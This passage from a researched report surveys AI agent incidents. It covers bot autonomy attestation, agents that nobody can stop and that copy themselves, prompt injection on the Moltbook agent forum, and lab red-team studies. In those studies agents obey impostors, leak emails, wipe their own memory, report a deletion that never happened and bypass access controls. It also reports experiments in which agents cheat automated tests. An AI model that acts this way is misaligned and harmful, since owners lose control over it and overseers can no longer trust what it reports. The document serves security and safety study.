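The proof has limits. People wrote the program, and the language model ran outside the TEE, on a commercial service that the developers had to trust to return the model's real output. Attestation also can't show whether a stranger persuaded a bot to do something. But it would have settled the question GOAT's traders were asking on 20 October, and similar doubts people later had about whether humans were writing posts on Moltbook.

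A Truth Terminal built like TEE_HEE would also have removed Ayrey's veto and published the drafts he held back, including those from the days when every branch promoted a coin. Adding the later crypto filter would have been a problem too, because changing the code changes its fingerprint. Anyone allowed to install a filter could also install instructions to praise a token, unless each new version went through public inspection first.

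The developers of TEE_HEE did not fully accept this trade-off. Seven days after launch, the program would print the account's credentials to a log so that a person could recover the account. From then on, nobody could be sure that the bot was writing alone. The announcement doesn't mention releasing the wallet key, so the bot's ether may have stayed out of reach. The developers could also unplug the single machine that ran the bot. This safeguard didn't weaken the proof of autonomy, because a person who can only switch a bot off cannot write its posts. Developers can therefore prove that a bot is autonomous while keeping the ability to stop it, but not while keeping the ability to correct it.

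### Agents that nobody can stop

Other designers may leave out the off switch. In June 2026 the academic Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3) published *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI and crypto interact. The review uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down and that may also control wallets and social media accounts. Someone might deploy such an agent deliberately, or an ordinary service agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself elsewhere.

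The review cites experiments in which models copied themselves on one machine. It also cites a study in which models managed many of the steps needed to spread to outside computers but did not complete the whole process, partly because they struggled with identity checks. The review stresses that models are improving quickly, so that limit may not last. Compared with a model that could spread this way, TEE_HEE was easy to stop because it had one machine and one account on a platform that could suspend it.

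Allen and colleagues point out that no operator can suspend a misbehaving agent on a blockchain, and that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done damage. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) notes that even the creator of a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, cannot alter it after deploying it. The review mentions, however, that the companies that issue the main dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, and do so to enforce sanctions. An agent that keeps its money in those tokens could therefore lose the use of it while continuing to run.

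The review also proposes limits that work without a person present. Spending caps and rate limits would restrict an agent from the start, and "circuit breakers" would suspend its permissions if it suddenly spent much faster than usual. These limits would have suited the Lobstar Wilde case but would not have affected GOAT, because Truth Terminal didn't need to spend anything to move the price.

One of the review's open research questions is how to detect and shut down an unstoppable agent. Attestation helps less than TEE_HEE might suggest, because it shows which program is running but not whether the program is safe. Judging its safety requires reading the code, which many companies keep secret. The review suggests having a language model inspect the secret code inside a TEE and publish a verdict tied to the code's fingerprint, but leaves open how well the model would resist code written to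 fool it.

Allen and colleagues also ask who counts as the operator when an agent holds its own keys and no human directs its transactions. US financial regulation is built around a person or company that runs a service, and here there may not be one. But someone wrote the agent's code, gave it a wallet and chose not to keep a way to stop it. That person can't intervene later, but before launch they could have added a spending cap or kept an off switch.

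## Moltbook: what happens when thousands of agents read each other's posts

Moltbook is a forum where agents post and people are supposed only to watch. The site made that claim in January 2026 for more than a million accounts, with almost nothing to back it up. TEE_HEE's developers, by contrast, had built a system to prove that no person was typing into a single X account. Aether argued with one other bot, but an agent on Moltbook can read hundreds of posts a day from agents its owner has never heard of, and it often has access to the owner's email, files and accounts.

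### How an agent joins and keeps returning

An owner usually starts by telling an agent to read a file of instructions on Moltbook's website. According to *Moltbook* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian business magazine Exame, the agent then registers itself and receives an access key and a link for its owner, who can claim the account by confirming an email address and posting a code on X.

OpenClaw agents return to Moltbook because of a task list in HEARTBEAT.md, a file the owner controls. Moltbook's instructions ask the agent to add an item to this list. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the item. If 30 minutes have passed since the last visit, the agent must download a separate file, named heartbeat.md in lowercase, from Moltbook's server and follow it. Moltbook controls this file, so owners who install Moltbook accept instructions that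 it has not written yet, and their agents will usually act on a change before the owners have seen it.

An owner's SOUL.md file sets an agent's personality and beliefs, and MEMORY.md carries information from one session to the next. The owner can also dictate a post. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a report by the security company Zenity Labs, notes that an OpenClaw agent told to publish an exact text does so at once. An owner who does this has directly chosen the post, while one who writes a personality file and leaves the agent running overnight has chosen its manner and schedule but not what it posts.

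An agent that reads posts on Moltbook can act on them elsewhere because the same language model can also call any tool its owner has connected. If a post recommends running a command and the model does so, the command runs on the owner's computer with the owner's permissions, without further involvement from Moltbook. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) points out that an attacker who steers an agent this way gains whatever access the agent already had, such as to inboxes, calendars and files.

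The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An ordinary Moltbook agent can easily have all three. Some posts are written to plant an instruction in an agent's stored memory so that the agent follows it in a later session, when the owner will have trouble connecting the action with the post.

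### From launch to Meta

Matt Schlicht, a technology entrepreneur, had AI write the code for Moltbook and opened the site on 27 or 28 January 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Their posts about consciousness and a crustacean religion called Crustafarianism spread quickly on other networks, and Elon Musk called the site the "very early stages of the singularity". The site went offline on 1 February because of a security failure and returned about 44 hours later. Every agent then needed new credentials.

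Activity peaked almost immediately. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) collected 2.19 million posts and 11.25 million comments from the first 61 days, and half of the comments were posted in the first nine days. Registrations reached 2.6 million by 12 February. Meta bought the site in March.

On 1 October Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents, only about 70,000 more than in early March. According to Exame, 214,000 of them, or 7.3%, were listed as verified and linked to a person. Neither number measures how many agents were active. Over the 61 days Ayan covers, only about 173,000 accounts had published a post.

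Exame also compared posts from the viral weeks with 12,225 posts from June to September. The ten busiest accounts wrote 6% of the early sample and 52% of the recent one. One account, neo_konsi_s2bw, wrote a tenth of the recent posts. Another, vina, averaged 410 posts a day, or one every three and a half minutes, although Moltbook's public limit is one every half hour. It is unclear whether these accounts have permission to exceed the limit or Moltbook has stopped enforcing it. The magazine sampled posts at four fixed times of day, so the 52% could be somewhat off if other agents were busier at other hours.

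The subjects of the posts also changed. The share of sampled posts that mentioned Crustafarianism fell from 16.7% to 0.7%, while the share about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. In September the most popular titles were about approvals that should expire and commands that stay queued after losing their authorisation. Exame does not attribute the change to Meta, because most of it happened from June onwards.

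### Who was posting?

Wiz, a cloud security company, raised the first serious doubts. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Wiz found about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents Moltbook then claimed. That is an average of 88 each, but probably few owners, if any, had close to that number. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, could register a million agents in minutes. If one person's script had created a million of the accounts, the other owners would have had about 30 each.

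Wiz also found a key in the website's code that let anyone read and change almost the whole database. The key exposed 1.5 million access tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and agents' private messages. An outsider could post as any agent or rewrite a popular agent's existing posts, and other agents would have read the text as that agent's own words. SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network* reports that the developer fixed the fault quickly after Wiz reported it. Because of the fault, an account's name is poor evidence of who wrote its posts from the first few days.

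Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 106,916 X accounts linked to Moltbook agents and concluded that there were no bot farms, because 99.99% of the accounts controlled exactly one agent. This seems to contradict Wiz, but Wiz counted the people behind all registrations, while Zerhoudi and colleagues could count only agents with a linked X account. One person can also have several X accounts. Of the linked accounts, 98.8% still had the default picture, and the median number of followers was zero. These accounts might belong to people who rarely use X, but someone registering a batch of agents would also create accounts like these.

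Other evidence suggests that batches of agents were common. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days and found signs of coordination in 13.7% of them, such as duplicate posts, matching hours of activity or numbered names. One family of names had 141 variants. The true share could be lower or higher, since unrelated owners may copy the same template and a careful operator can vary the names.

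*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from those influenced by people. An agent that posts on its own timer should leave fairly even gaps between posts, while an owner who steps in will make the gaps less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's gaps by their mean, and classified agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. The data covered 55,932 agents over fourteen days, but Li could classify only the 9,838 that had posted at least five times. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear.

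The score has trouble with quite ordinary behaviour. Suppose an agent wakes on a fixed timer and posts with probability *p* each time. Its score is then

√(1 − *p*),

which is about 0.95 for an agent that posts on one visit in ten. It would count as unclear, although nobody had touched it. The shutdown causes a larger problem. An agent that posted every four hours for the whole fortnight, except while the site was down, would have 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44. Its score would be 1.02, just inside the human-influenced group. Unless the calculation leaves the shutdown out, the 54.8% is too high.

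A low score doesn't establish autonomy either. A script that posts the same advertisement every three minutes is perfectly regular, even though a person chose every word of the advertisement.

Li's best supporting evidence comes from the restart. Agents could not return until their owners entered new credentials, and 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, a far higher share than among authors overall. So irregular accounts did tend to have attentive owners. But an attentive owner may not be dictating posts, and Li's other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, did not correlate with timing.

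Li's finding about famous episodes is narrower and more convincing. Li traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them and found that none was clearly autonomous. Four phenomena began with accounts that had irregular patterns, one was encouraged by Moltbook's design, and one was mixed. Some of the most widely shared screenshots showed posts that never existed on the site, or came from accounts that people used for marketing.

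### Most posts were token claims

Ayan found that 62.8% of Moltbook posts were instructions for claiming or launching tokens, or for registering wallets, rather than conversation. Most of these posts used MBC-20, a protocol that outside developers had adapted from a similar scheme on Bitcoin. The typical post was a short line of code giving the protocol's name, the operation "mint", a ticker such as CLAW, and an amount.

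A program outside Moltbook reads the feed and credits the agent that wrote such a post with the number of tokens it asked for. The agent can link a wallet through another post and later claim the tokens on the Base blockchain. Ayan counted the posts but not the claims, so it is unclear how many of these tokens ever reached a wallet or were sold.

No other case from 2024 to 2026 turned posts into token requests on this scale, but bots persuading bots had little to do with it. On 9 February, the busiest day, token requests made up 96% of all posts. Only 8.2% of token requests received any comment. Fewer than 4% of the accounts that posted both claimed tokens and wrote ordinary posts, so the agents collecting CLAW were mostly not the ones debating consciousness.

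Among authors who wrote both conversational and token posts and stayed at least a week, 59.1% moved towards conversation over time and 19.0% towards token posts. Ayan suggests that owners set their agents to claim tokens first and gave them other work later, perhaps because the rewards had shrunk. If that is right, people chose the activity even when they chose none of the individual posts. Zhang and colleagues found the same CLAW request posted 2,411 times under 136 names, which looks like a few operators collecting as much as they could.

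### Counting risky posts

Several teams tried to measure how much of the feed might lead an agent to do something it shouldn't. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They counted a post as action-inducing if it contained any word from a list they had drawn up, which included "run", "use", "should" and "steps", and 18.4% of posts did.

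Manik and Wang then sorted the comments by keyword and found that action-inducing posts attracted more warnings than other posts. They read this as a sign that agents were beginning to correct one another, but some of these apparent corrections may be agents agreeing about security. A post that warns readers never to run unsigned code counts as action-inducing because it contains the word "run", and a reply agreeing that running it would be unsafe counts as a correction. Most comments fitted none of the categories, and among the rest, endorsements outnumbered warnings.

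For *When Agents Talk*, the company 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February. The model labelled 18.28% of them as harmful. Manipulative posts made up 12.88% of the total, toxic ones 3.7% and malicious ones 1.48%, with a few harmful posts left unsorted. Human reviewers checked about 400 posts across the categories and disagreed with the model most often about which posts were manipulative, and that category accounts for 70% of the harmful posts. The malicious figure is more reliable because a security specialist reviewed the posts that the model had flagged as malicious. Those posts included attempts to steal access keys and commands to install unknown software.

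Two accounts, probably with one operator, published 7,179 harmful posts on 31 January, 4,999 of them in a single minute. Without them, the harmful share of posts would fall from 18.28% to about 15.6%. An agent that checked the site during that burst might have seen nothing else, but could have missed the posts entirely if it checked the next day.

Zhang and colleagues searched posts and comments for known attack patterns and found them in about 4%. The attacks they considered most consequential urged agents to free themselves from human control and did not look technical. Attack posts received vote scores six times as high as other posts on average.

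Zerhoudi and colleagues got the highest figure, 27.6%, from a filtered set of about 2.5 million posts and comments. They began with 44,376 labelled posts, then gave each remaining item the label of the group of examples it most resembled. Ten authors wrote a fifth of everything the method marked as toxic, manipulative or malicious.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Items examined | What counted | Share |
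|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | Early snapshot | 39,026 posts | Any word from a list suggesting action | 18.4% |
| *When Agents Talk* | 28 January to 13 February | 228,684 posts | Harmful, as judged by a language model | 18.28% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | 483,065 posts and comments | Text matching a pattern of attack | About 4% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 2,494,810 posts and comments | Harmful, as judged by similarity to labelled examples | 27.6% |

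The near match between 18.4% and 18.28% is a coincidence, because the two studies count different things. "You should back up your memory file" counts only in the first study, and a plain insult counts only in the second. The 18.28% and 27.6% figures describe similar categories, but the lower figure covers only posts and the higher figure covers mostly comments, so the difference does not show that Moltbook became more dangerous.

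Filtering can change a percentage as much as a change in behaviour can. If 62.8% of posts are token claims and a researcher removes them, every other kind of post's share rises by a factor of about 2.7 (1 / (1 − 0.628)), even if no agent changes its behaviour. Even a simple measurement depends heavily on the sample. The median wait for a first comment was 16 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' nine days of data, 55 seconds in Zerhoudi and colleagues' 40 days, and 18.5 minutes in Ayan's 61 days.

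### What agents did with Moltbook's own instructions

In a 40-day study of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, Zerhoudi and colleagues mainly examined whether Moltbook worked as a social network. More than 91% of authors never returned to a thread they had started. Of the pairs in which one agent addressed another, only 3.3% were reciprocal, compared with at least 22% on the human networks the study cites. A language model trained to recognise arguments classified 64.6% of comments as having no argumentative link to the post.

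Ayan reports a slightly more favorable result, that comments were measurably closer in meaning to the posts they answered than to randomly chosen posts. The two results are compatible, because a comment can be on topic without supporting or disputing anything. An agent can evidently respond to the subject of a stranger's post without entering into a conversation, and that is enough for a malicious instruction to work.

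Archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files then let Zerhoudi and colleagues compare behaviour before and after six changes.

| Change in 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|
| 31 January: a limit on comments | No visible effect |
| 5 February: visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts receiving any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February: limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
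| 14 February: no crypto promotion in the main community | Crypto posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February: puzzles before posting, looser advice on following | All posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March: heartbeat.md rewritten | All posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

The paper concludes that hard limits change agents' behaviour at once, but that agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes a step in the list they execute. For example, Moltbook's reference file had long included advice to upvote good contributions, yet 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. The rewritten heartbeat.md, which lists the steps agents execute, included a direct instruction to upvote what they enjoyed, and the share of comments with upvotes rose.

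The evidence for hard limits is strong, at least for the rule on new agents, but the evidence about soft guidance is weaker than the conclusion suggests. After the rewrite, the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly. The new file also made replying to one's own threads the top priority, but that behaviour did not increase. Only four days of data followed the change, so agents may have needed more time to respond to it.

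The researchers also had no comparison group that kept the old instructions. The new rule may have contributed to the fall in crypto posts after 14 February, but the rush to claim tokens had peaked five days earlier and was already fading. Crypto's share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, and it rose above 50% after the changes of 25 February.

When Moltbook edited heartbeat.md to tell agents not to post merely because time had passed, the number of posts fell by about half. No owner had to approve the change. Whoever controls the file can alter what a large population of agents does within an hour, and Meta has controlled it since March.

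### Posting an instruction is not the same as obeying it

The percentages for risky posts don't measure how often agents did what the posts asked. Manik and Wang say they could not tell whether any agent carried out an instruction, and *When Agents Talk* did not try to measure it. Zhang and colleagues come closer. They classed 4.9% of replies to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, while 17% discussed the attack as an interesting philosophical idea. But replies don't reliably show what an agent did, because it can write "done" without having done anything or run a command without commenting.

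Zenity Labs found direct evidence that at least some agents act outside the feed because of a stranger's post. In less than a week, its campaign of posts drew about 1,600 visits to a harmless link from more than 1,000 distinct internet addresses in over 70 countries.

The company sells security for AI agents and had a reason to present the result dramatically. Its figure counts internet addresses, so two agents on one home network would appear as one, and an agent that changed networks could appear twice. Nobody knows how many agents saw the posts and ignored them, so nobody can estimate how often agents obey. Agents also open links routinely, and many that would open one might still refuse to send money or have none to send. Laboratory experiments can better measure how readily OpenClaw agents follow riskier requests.

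Even a very low rate of obedience could matter, because agents read so much. Zenity Labs found that a routine visit fetched the 15 newest posts. At one visit every half hour, that makes 720 posts a day, of which about 11 would be malicious at the rate 10a Labs measured. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent obeys one malicious post in 10,000, and that each post is an independent chance. After a month and some 320 such posts, the probability that it has obeyed at least one is

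1 − 0.9999³²⁰ ≈ 3.1%.

Among 30,000 active agents, that would be more than 900. The real number could be far lower, since many malicious posts are copies of one another and an agent that ignores the first copy will probably ignore the rest. It could be higher if a new trick works, because so many agents run on the same few models.

### MOLT, fake skills and missing victims

A token called MOLT reached a market capitalisation of $93 million and then crashed, according to *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* (MacCleery, 2026). The agents hardly discussed it. Zhang and colleagues found only 35 posts explicitly about the token, although the letters "MOLT" appeared in 44,094, mostly because they are part of the site's name. Publicity about Moltbook among human traders is a more likely cause of the rise than conversation among agents. People who bought near the top and sold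 after the crash lost money. None of these sources gives a total, and as with LUM, the fall in market capitalisation would greatly overstate their losses.

Agents also get new abilities from ClawHub, a marketplace for "skills", which are packages of instructions and code. Nolan reports that researchers found 14 fake skills uploaded within days, all posing as crypto trading tools. One reached the marketplace's front page and tricked people into running a command that could steal data or empty a wallet. Tran reports that hundreds of skills contain malware.

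Of the 971,325 links that Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted from Moltbook posts and comments, 48.4% pointed to ClawHub, but they don't say how many led to malicious skills. A harmful chain would need only a comment recommending a malicious skill, an agent or owner who installs it, and a wallet the skill can access. None of these works traces an actual loss through all three steps.

Some posts were written to manipulate agents directly. An assessment of the site's first 72 hours found 506 prompt injections, and Tran reports that one actor was behind most of them. MacCleery describes them as attempts to make agents transfer funds, but Tran's examples concern upvotes, follows and calls to other software. SecurityWeek reports that the security firm Permiso separately found agents promoting schemes to push up a token's price, and others telling agents to delete their own accounts.

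Agents also gave away secrets. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) examined 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first twelve days and found access keys, passwords and wallet seed phrases. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested the keys they could check in their own dataset. None worked, but some were already several days old, and their owners may have cancelled them.

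MacCleery writes that "actual money was lost" but names no victim, amount or transaction. Blockchain records don't supply these details either. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 different Ethereum addresses in Moltbook posts and comments, of which 3,529 had a transaction history. In a random sample, several of the transactions happened well before the posts, so the posts can't have caused them.

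The exposed database, the malicious skills and the crash of MOLT are well documented, but no theft that began with one Moltbook agent reading another's post is, although it would not be surprising if some had happened. People noticed Grok's losses because its wallet was famous and anyone could watch it, but an owner whose agent sent away $50 might never find out which post caused it.

### Theatre or an early economy?

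*MIT Technology Review* called Moltbook "peak AI theater", which seems about right for the episodes that made the site famous. People could write through any agent they owned and, for a few days, through agents they didn't own. Agents posted most during American and European business hours, even though software can post at any hour. In October, Exame still found 651 comments in which agents had apparently posted their instructions by mistake, including one that began by noting that the user wanted a short and genuine comment.

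The word "theatre" suits the rest of the site less well, because the operators behind the hundreds of thousands of posts that claimed CLAW wanted tokens, not an audience. "Economy" is too strong a word, because claiming a token on Moltbook didn't require an exchange with anyone else. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 48.46% of posts and comments about tokens, deals and incentives as malicious, a higher share than for any other subject. Zenity Labs looked for large-scale collaboration among autonomous agents and didn't find it.

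Better evidence of commerce between agents may lie outside Moltbook. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) examined 605 wallets belonging to publishers of services that agents can call, and found that 445 had made at least one successful transaction in the period studied, for a total of 87,359 transactions. But 76 wallets on one blockchain accounted for 43% of these, and the identifiable activity was mainly moving tokens, exchanging them and granting permission to spend them. This shows that the wallets were in use, but not that agents were buying one another's services.

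On the available evidence, Moltbook was mostly automation directed by people. Owners chose to claim tokens, advertise or let a chatbot chat, and the software repeated those choices thousands of times. Despite its size, Moltbook is therefore a weaker example of bots setting off one another's transactions than Aether and Clanker were. The human direction is less reassuring about security. *When Agents Talk* points out that an attack can succeed whether an agent or a person wrote it, because the agent reading the post can't reliably tell the difference.

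## Controlled studies of agents that take instructions from others

On Moltbook, outsiders can see what an agent posts but usually not what it does after reading someone else's post. In a laboratory, researchers run the agents themselves, keep the logs and can check whether an agent actually deleted a file. Two studies from 2026 took this approach. One let twenty researchers interact freely with six agents and recorded what went wrong. The other gave thousands of agents nearly identical tasks and changed one detail at a time, which makes it possible to identify what caused the agents to misbehave.

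### Owners, non-owners and providers

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February 2026. Each agent had email, a Discord account, and its own virtual machine with a command line. Four (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model, and two (Doug and Mira) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the twenty researchers made ordinary requests, and others tried to break the agents.

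The study separates three roles. An agent's *owner* operates it, and a *non-owner* is anyone else who communicates with it. The *provider* supplies the language model, and so influences the agent's behavior in ways the owner may not see. For example, when researchers asked Quinn about politically sensitive news, its replies broke off with "an unknown error", which the study attributes to Moonshot AI's service.

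In the thefts from Grok's wallet, xAI was both Grok's owner and its provider, and the strangers who got Grok to post payment instructions were non-owners. Only an owner has the authority to spend an agent's money or give away its files. But OpenClaw identifies the owner to the language model only in text, so prompt injection can make a non-owner appear to be the owner.

### Whose instructions did the agents follow?

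The agents Doug and Mira carried out most of what non-owners asked, including listing, creating and transferring files, although the requests did not benefit their owner. Another agent, Ash, gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. The researcher had presented the request as an urgent way to fix a technical problem.

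An agent named Jarvis refused when someone other than its owner asked for a social security number in one of the owner's emails. When the same person asked for the emails themselves, Jarvis supplied the number along with bank and medical details. The agents mostly refused requests that looked harmful and granted those that didn't, and a request to launch a token looks harmless no matter who makes it.

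A researcher whom Ash had already refused changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. There, Ash accepted the display name as proof of identity, wiped its memory and configuration files, and handed over administrative access.

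Like a later agent in a delegation chain, Ash could not see the earlier doubts. Checking the permanent ID would have protected Ash but not Grok's wallet, because Bankrbot had identified Grok's account correctly.

### A loop of one hour, or of nine days

The researchers began studying loops because of a false alarm. Two agents seemed unable to stop answering each other, and the owner panicked and took down Flux. It turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the agents going.

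A non-owner then deliberately tried to produce a loop in four ways. The first was to have Ash watch its files until they stopped changing, and Ash finished after about three minutes. The second was a task in which each check changed the file Ash was checking. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In the third attempt, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code to compare. That exchange ended after about six minutes.

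In the fourth attempt, the non-owner told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question. The paper's first version reported that this exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the units of text a language model processes, not crypto tokens). The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* repeated both figures. In the corrected text, Shapira and colleagues put the length at about one hour and give no token count. The shorter figure is more reliable because the corrected text links the episode to the raw logs.

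The harm a loop does depends less on how long it lasts than on what each reply can trigger. Even at the original figure of 60,000 tokens, the bill would have been only 60 cents at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. The loop between Aether and Clanker produced thirteen tradable assets within half an hour.

Unlike Aether, Ash and Flux could also end their exchange. Their replies depended on scheduled tasks that they could delete, and both did. In a separate case, Ash had the same problem as Aether. A researcher pressed it to leave the Discord server, and Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. It kept replying whenever someone new addressed it because it could not ignore a message.

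The agents Doug and Mira also let their storage use grow without warning their owners. A researcher asked them to remember all their conversations, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth.

### Unsafe practices passed from agent to agent

One researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write rules for the Discord server and keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules, and later added instructions to them. Ash then tried to talk other agents into shutting down and removed several people from the server. Ash refused about half the time at first, but the researcher kept rewording the instructions until it complied in every case.

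Ash also sent the link to Jarvis, although the researcher hadn't asked it to and the rules didn't require it. This gave the researcher a possible route to a second agent without further effort, though the study doesn't report that Jarvis did anything harmful as a result. Agents that follow Moltbook's heartbeat.md also depend on a text that their owners don't control.

After the two weeks, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it about a made-up emergency and asked it to spread the news. Ash emailed a false accusation to its whole contact list, and within minutes members of the laboratory were asking about it. Ash also tried to post the story on Moltbook, but its account was under suspension at the time.

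The agents also shared useful knowledge through the same channel. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two worked out why the method worked on Doug's machine but not on Mira's. Doug also warned Mira that a researcher was making the same suspicious request to both of them. Mira replied that it would stop complying, but the researchers found no lasting note of this in its memory files, so the new policy may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

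### Tasks reported as done

Ash's most damaging report concerned an email containing a non-owner's secret. The non-owner asked Ash to delete the email, but Ash had no tool for that. With the non-owner's approval, Ash reset its mail program instead and reported that the job was done. The email was still on the mail company's server, where Ash's owner could read it. The reset had only cut off Ash's access, and the owner had to reinstall the program.

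An agent that receives a report from another agent will build on it unless it can check the facts independently. It can check a crypto payment on the ledger, but the ledger doesn't show whether the bot's operator approved the transfer.

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often agents fail to report what they have done. The researchers gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated harmless faults, such as a missing file or web page. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent responded in ways the study classed as unsafe, such as searching private files or trying to get round access controls. The agents did not report half of this behaviour to the user.

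The study did not test OpenClaw, so its results don't show how typical Ash was. They do show that the software around a model matters as much as the model. When a web page was missing, OpenAI's coding agent Codex made false or unsupported claims in 80 of 120 runs. Three other agent programs using the same model, GPT-5, did so in one or two runs each.

### What the agents refused

Ash rejected more than 14 versions of an attack in which a researcher tried to make it broadcast hidden instructions to other agents. Some versions disguised the instructions as code, an image or an official configuration change. Ash also refused to forge the sender of an email, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis had given away private emails but refused to alter them on the server.

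The agents Doug and Mira turned down someone who emailed them claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. They were right, but their reasoning was poor. They asked the Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have answered yes. Each then treated the other's agreement as confirmation, although both had relied on the same account.

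### Limits of the two-week study

The project's website lists ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour, but these counts can't be used to measure how often agents fail, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses, changed their approach when an attempt failed, and did not record every unsuccessful one. Several of them tried to impersonate Ash's owner without success before one found a way. The study does prove that each vulnerability can occur, since that takes only one example.

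The researchers also went against OpenClaw's security advice, as the paper acknowledges, by letting strangers message agents with unrestricted command lines. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, one installation should serve a single operator or a team whose members trust one another, because everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use its tools.

That is a fair objection to applying the results to OpenClaw when people use it as intended. It applies less to launch bots, which exist to take orders from strangers. Their operators can still follow another part of the advice, which is to assume that someone will manipulate the model and to limit the damage this can do.

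People also started most of what the agents did. The agents rarely scheduled tasks for themselves unless told to, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. Scheduled tasks often failed to run until an update on 10 February, which may partly explain this, but Shapira and colleagues saw no increase in initiative afterwards. Their study is therefore better evidence about how agents respond to requests than about whether they would start a chain on their own.

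A later study, *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026), measured how often OpenClaw acted without its user's agreement. The researchers built a simulated world of businesses and people with traps in it, such as a request that hinted at sending an email without authorising it. OpenClaw did something its user had not agreed to in 46 of 174 trap runs (26%). In matched tasks where acting was the right choice, it succeeded in 401 of 438 runs, so it was not acting or refusing at random.

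The researchers work for Wajo AI, which sells a rival assistant that did much better. But Claude Opus 5.5 with only basic instructions went wrong in 43 of 174 runs, almost as often as OpenClaw, so the result is not limited to OpenClaw. The 26% failure rate comes from situations the researchers designed to be tempting, and the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

### Does seeing a cheat cause cheating?

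When one agent misbehaves after another, the second may have copied the first or may have been about to misbehave anyway, and it is seldom possible to tell which from real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of agents that seemed to pick up bad behaviour from a shared message board, but notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

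*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six commercial models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with several automatic tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the expected wrong answer, which its instructions forbade.

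When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where each submission was automatically labeled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These two percentages do not prove that agents copied each other, because teammates worked on the same problem and several might have cheated independently if it was unusually easy to cheat on. So Vaid took the code of a real cheater from this experiment, planted it in the records of new agents, and changed one feature at a time. The agents in each comparison had the same model, problems and rule against cheating, and Vaid decided what each one saw, so a large difference between the groups must come from the feature that changed. Vaid also fixed the design, the number of agents and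 the main measure before each experiment, which prevented choosing flattering comparisons afterwards.

The table gives some of the results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most.

| What changed | Cheated without the change | Cheated with the change |
|---|---|---|
| The record shows one accepted cheat | 44% | 96% |
| A line says that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
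| A teammate warns against an unlabelled cheat | 64% | 21% |
| A second teammate adds a warning | 15% | 3% |

The 44% in the first row is far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the team instructions included a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of agents in teams with an empty record, only 4 of 68 did. Describing how code gets accepted was enough to start the cheating, even when agents had no earlier cheating to copy.

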